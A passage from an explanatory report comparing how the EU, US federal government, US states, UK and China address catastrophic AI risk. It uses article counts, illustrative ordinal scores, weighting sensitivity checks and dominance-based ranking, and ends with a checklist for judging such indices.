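An ordinal, itemised comparison needs much less. It ranks clauses without measuring the distance between them, and it handles one function at a time without producing a total. For each clause, the coder asks what an authority can lawfully do to a company that ignores it, which a competent local lawyer can usually answer. One jurisdiction ranks above another on a function only if its rule is at least as strong on both force and coverage, and stronger on at least one. On incident reporting, the EU and California each rank above Britain. Neither ranks above the other, because the EU's duty covered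 the Hugging Face breach but California's deadline is firmer.

This reply works well for the EU, the American states and Britain, where a company's lawyers can read most of what binds it, but less well for China. If unpublished instructions influence companies more than published regulations do, the scale ranks Chinese texts in the wrong order, and itemising them will not correct it. Researchers can still report the formal level of each Chinese text, but they should not infer from it how Chinese companies behave unless lawyers or officials there have explained which texts companies are afraid to ignore.

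## Putting the four together: a worked comparison

About 3.5% of the AI Act's articles are devoted to systemic risk, compared with 83% of the commitments in the EU's code of practice. Both counts are correct, so a critic could use the first to argue that the EU neglects catastrophic risk, or the second to argue that it focuses on little else.

### One law, several percentages

The 3.5% comes from counting only articles that are wholly about models with systemic risk. Four of the original 113 articles qualify: Articles 51, 52 and 55, and Article 90 on alerts from the Scientific Panel. For the code, a commitment counts if it is in the Safety and Security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists ten of these, plus one commitment on documentation and one on copyright.

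| What is counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with "systemic risk" in the heading | 3 of 113 | 2.7% |
| Articles wholly about systemic risk | 4 of 113 | 3.5% |
| Articles 51 to 55, taken as a block | 5 of 113 | 4.4% |
| Articles that use the term at all | At least 12 of 113 | At least 10.6% |
| Articles wholly about systemic risk, within the chapter on general-purpose models | 3 of 6 | 50% |
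| Safety and security commitments in the code | 10 of 12 | 83% |

The count of 113 articles is out of date. The Digital Omnibus inserted six more, with numbers such as 4a and 75b, so the last is still Article 113, but the web page *All 119 EU AI Act articles* now lists 119. None of the six is about systemic risk, so the strict share has fallen to 3.4%. Plotting that share over time would make EU interest in systemic risk appear to decline, although the EU's duties on the subject had not changed.

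The 83% applies only to providers with systemic-risk obligations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of these, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For any other signatory, only the other two commitments apply, so the share devoted to safety is zero. The count also gives a commitment to keep records the same weight as a commitment to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

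The share of articles is the better measure of how much of EU AI law concerns systemic risk, and the share of commitments is the better measure of what a company such as OpenAI has promised to do. Neither share is useful for comparing the EU with California. SB 53 would score far higher than the AI Act under the strict rule because it deals with little besides catastrophic risk, whereas the AI Act also covers hiring software and medical devices.

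### Scoring five rows

Scoring each form of attention separately avoids this problem but requires more judgement. The scores below are only illustrative and do not come from any government or published index. They convert the verdicts on each jurisdiction into numbers from 0 to 3, with separate rows for the US federal government and the states.

| Score | Mention | Duty | Enforcement | Resources |
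|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names none of the three pathways | None | No known use of powers | None |
| 1 | Names one or two | Binding rules, mainly about other harms | First requests, or an isolated action | Scattered testing, or agencies that mainly handle reports |
| 2 | Names all three | Companies must disclose their approach and keep their promises | Formal proceedings | A public body with staff who test advanced models |
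| 3 | Names all three and describes at least one at catastrophic scale | Companies must assess and reduce the risk | Repeated penalties or restrictions | Such a body with at least 100 technical staff |

In the next table, a question mark means that the evidence would also support a score one point higher or lower.

| | Mention | Duty | Enforcement | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | **2** Names all three pathways but gives no clear scale | **3?** Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks | **1** Formal requests for information | **2?** About 40 safety staff |
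| US federal government | **1?** The AI Action Plan names CBRN and cyber risks | **0** No general duty | **1?** One reported order against one company | **2?** CAISI tests models, but its budget is not broken down |
| US states | **3** Statutes define all three at catastrophic scale | **2** Safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reports | **1?** California has only begun to apply its law | **1** Agencies mainly receive reports |
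| UK | **3?** A research agenda describes permanent loss of control | **0** No statute | **0** No duty to enforce | **3** £60 million a year planned, and over 100 technical experts |
| China | **3?** TC260 describes AI competing with humanity for control | **1?** The assessment before release mainly concerns content | **0?** No public case | **1?** State institutes test models, but no total is known |

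China's score for resources is a placeholder. Scoring it 0 would have treated the lack of a published budget as a lack of effort. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several measures into one index, advises considering different ways to fill such gaps.

### What the weights do

The simplest ranking adds up the four scores. A reader who cares mainly about what governments make companies do could triple the duty and enforcement scores before adding. A reader more interested in what officials worry about and fund could triple mention and resources instead, which would give Britain (3 × 3) + 0 + 0 + (3 × 3) = 18.

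| | Equal weights | Duty and enforcement × 3 | Mention and resources × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 8 (1st) | 16 (1st) | 16 (2nd) |
| US states | 7 (2nd) | 13 (2nd) | 15 (3rd) |
| UK | 6 (3rd) | 6 (joint last) | 18 (1st) |
| China | 5 (4th) | 7 (3rd) | 13 (4th) |
| US federal government | 4 (5th) | 6 (joint last) | 10 (5th) |

Britain can rank first or joint last on the same evidence. The other four stay in the same order throughout: the EU, US states, China, and the US federal government.

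If mention and resources count *k* times as much as the other two columns, Britain scores 6*k*, the states 4*k* + 3 and the EU 4*k* + 4. Britain passes the states once *k* exceeds 1.5, and takes the lead from the EU once *k* exceeds 2. No fact about AI policy can settle whether a well-funded institute matters 1.9 or 2.1 times as much as a legal duty. The OECD handbook warns that the choice of weights can become a political dispute, and the British government would have an obvious reason to prefer a weight above 2.

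Adding scores also assumes that every step between levels is the same size, but these numbers, like the levels of legal force, show only an order. If the top level for resources were labelled 6 instead of 3, Britain would lead under equal weights with 9 points, even though the ranking on resources would be unchanged.

Merging the two American rows can be just as misleading. If the United States gets the higher of its two scores in each column, it ties with the EU for first place with 8 points, but the federal government gets credit for state laws it opposes. If it gets the average, it has 5.5 points and comes third of four, behind Britain, and California loses points for the lack of a federal statute.

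### Moving the doubtful scores

Eleven of the 20 scores have a question mark. The reasons differ, and some of the scores could move either way:

- **EU duty, down.** A court might rule that the research exemption covers escapes during testing.
- **EU resources, down.** The safety chapter's chairs supported a unit of 100 people, well over twice its present size. The AI Act now says that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text. The amending law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also asks for enough permanent expert staff, but gives no number.
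- **Federal mention, up.** The Action Plan's passage on controlling AI systems could count as naming loss of control.
- **Federal enforcement, either way.** The score depends on one congressman's account of an order, but that order reportedly took two models offline.
- **Federal resources, either way.** Nobody has separated CAISI's work on catastrophic risk from the rest.
- **State enforcement, either way.** California has sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents, but under a general business law, and there is no public case under SB 53.
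- **British mention, down.** The 3 comes from a research agenda, and a ministerial announcement would earn less.
- **Chinese mention, down.** The 3 depends on wording in version 2.0 of TC260's framework.
- **Chinese duty, either way.** The assessment before release is strict but barely concerns catastrophe.
- **Chinese enforcement, up.** Regulators may have acted in private.
- **Chinese resources, either way.** The score is a placeholder.

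That makes 16 possible one-point moves. Under equal weights, 14 of them produce a tie with the row above or below, because the totals are only one point apart. The other two push the federal government further into last place. Reversing the order of two rows takes at least two moves. For example, if the EU's score for duty falls to 2 and the states' score for enforcement rises to 2, the states lead the EU by 8 points to 7.

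With the other weights, changing a triple-weighted score by one point changes the total by three, which is sometimes enough to reverse a ranking. For example, when mention and resources count triple, raising China's resources score to 2 lifts its total from 13 to 16, above the states' 15.

The EU and the American states each score higher than the federal government under all three sets of weights and after every one of these moves. Their smallest lead is three points under equal weights, where one move changes a total by one point, and five points under the other sets, where one move changes it by at most three. Both would still lead if any other single score in the table were wrong by a point, but might not if several scores were wrong at once or if someone chose more extreme weights.

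### Ranking without weights

Rows can be compared without choosing weights by using dominance, the rule that put the EU and California above Britain on incident reporting. One row dominates another only if it is at least as high in every column and higher in at least one.

*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proved that a ranking based on a weighted sum holds under every possible set of weights only if the higher-ranked row scores at least as high in every column. No set of non-negative weights can put such a row behind, but a row that is lower in even one column loses if that column gets all the weight. The rule also works for scores that show only an order, because renumbering the levels in the same order doesn't change which row is higher in a column.

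Only two of the ten pairs meet this test. The EU outranks the US federal government, and the American states outrank China. The other eight pairs are unranked, including every one that involves Britain.

Some unranked pairs are closer to a ranking than others. Foster and colleagues measure this by asking how much of the total weight could move from its starting position to any other before the order might reverse. The calculation needs the average lead per column and the largest gap in the other direction:

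robustness = lead ÷ (lead + largest opposite gap)

The EU, for instance, leads the states by a total of one point across the four columns, an average of 0.25, but trails them by one point on mention. Its robustness is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 20%. The EU leads or at worst ties as long as 80% of the weight is split equally among the columns, wherever the other 20% goes.

| Higher total | Lower total | Where the lower one leads | Robustness |
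|---|---|---|---|
| EU | US federal government | Nowhere | 100% |
| US states | China | Nowhere | 100% |
| EU | China | Mention | 43% |
| US states | US federal government | Resources | 43% |
| EU | UK | Mention, resources | 33% |
| UK | US federal government | Enforcement | 33% |
| EU | US states | Mention | 20% |
| UK | China | Duty | 20% |
| China | US federal government | Enforcement, resources | 20% |
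| US states | UK | Resources | 11% |

The percentages below 100% are only a rough guide because, like the totals, they assume that the levels are evenly spaced. The two figures of 100% don't depend on that assumption. Foster and colleagues found a similar mix of robust and fragile comparisons in the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards. Many of its country comparisons held whatever weights were chosen, but many of those among the top ten countries were fragile.

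A ranking based on dominance doesn't depend on the weights, but it can change if a score is wrong. The EU would no longer rank above the US federal government if the EU's resources score fell to 1, or if the federal score for enforcement or resources rose by a point. The US states would no longer rank above China if China's resources score rose to 2, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it should. In each case, the pair would become unranked rather than reversed.

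Four of the 16 moves would add a pair. If China's mention fell to 2, for example, the EU would outrank it.

Each extra column makes it harder for one row to outrank another, because the lower row may be ahead in that column. Without resources, the least well measured column, five pairs can be ranked: the EU and the states each outrank the federal government, the states also outrank Britain and China, and China outranks Britain. The ranking of China over Britain shows the risk of dropping columns to get a fuller ranking, since it ignores resources, Britain's greatest strength, and puts China ahead because of an assessment that mostly concerns content.

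### Judging someone else's comparison

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building an index, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. A reader who has only the finished comparison can't check every step, but can use these eight questions to find the errors most likely to change a ranking of governments on catastrophic AI risk.

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
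| What did the researchers count, and out of what total? | Choosing a unit that gives the desired answer, as with 3.5% and 83% |
| How much harm makes a risk catastrophic? | Counting faulty medical devices or biased hiring software as catastrophe |
| Do all the texts come from the same level of government and have similar legal force? | Crediting Washington with California's law, or treating a research agenda as equal to a statute |
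| What is the cut-off date, and which version of each text did they use? | Scoring a revoked order, or mistaking six new articles for a loss of interest |
| Did a second person check the coding, in each language? | Mistaking a coder's habits for a government's policy. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the archive's entry for the AI Act, carries a notice that its thematic tags still await a second editor's review |
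| How did they score missing information? | Turning secrecy into a zero, most often for China |
| Can a reader trace every total back to its separate scores and their reasons? | Hiding a serious gap, such as Britain's two zeros behind a total of 6 |
| Does the ranking survive different weights and a one-point change in any doubtful score? | Presenting a preference or a coin-toss as a finding |
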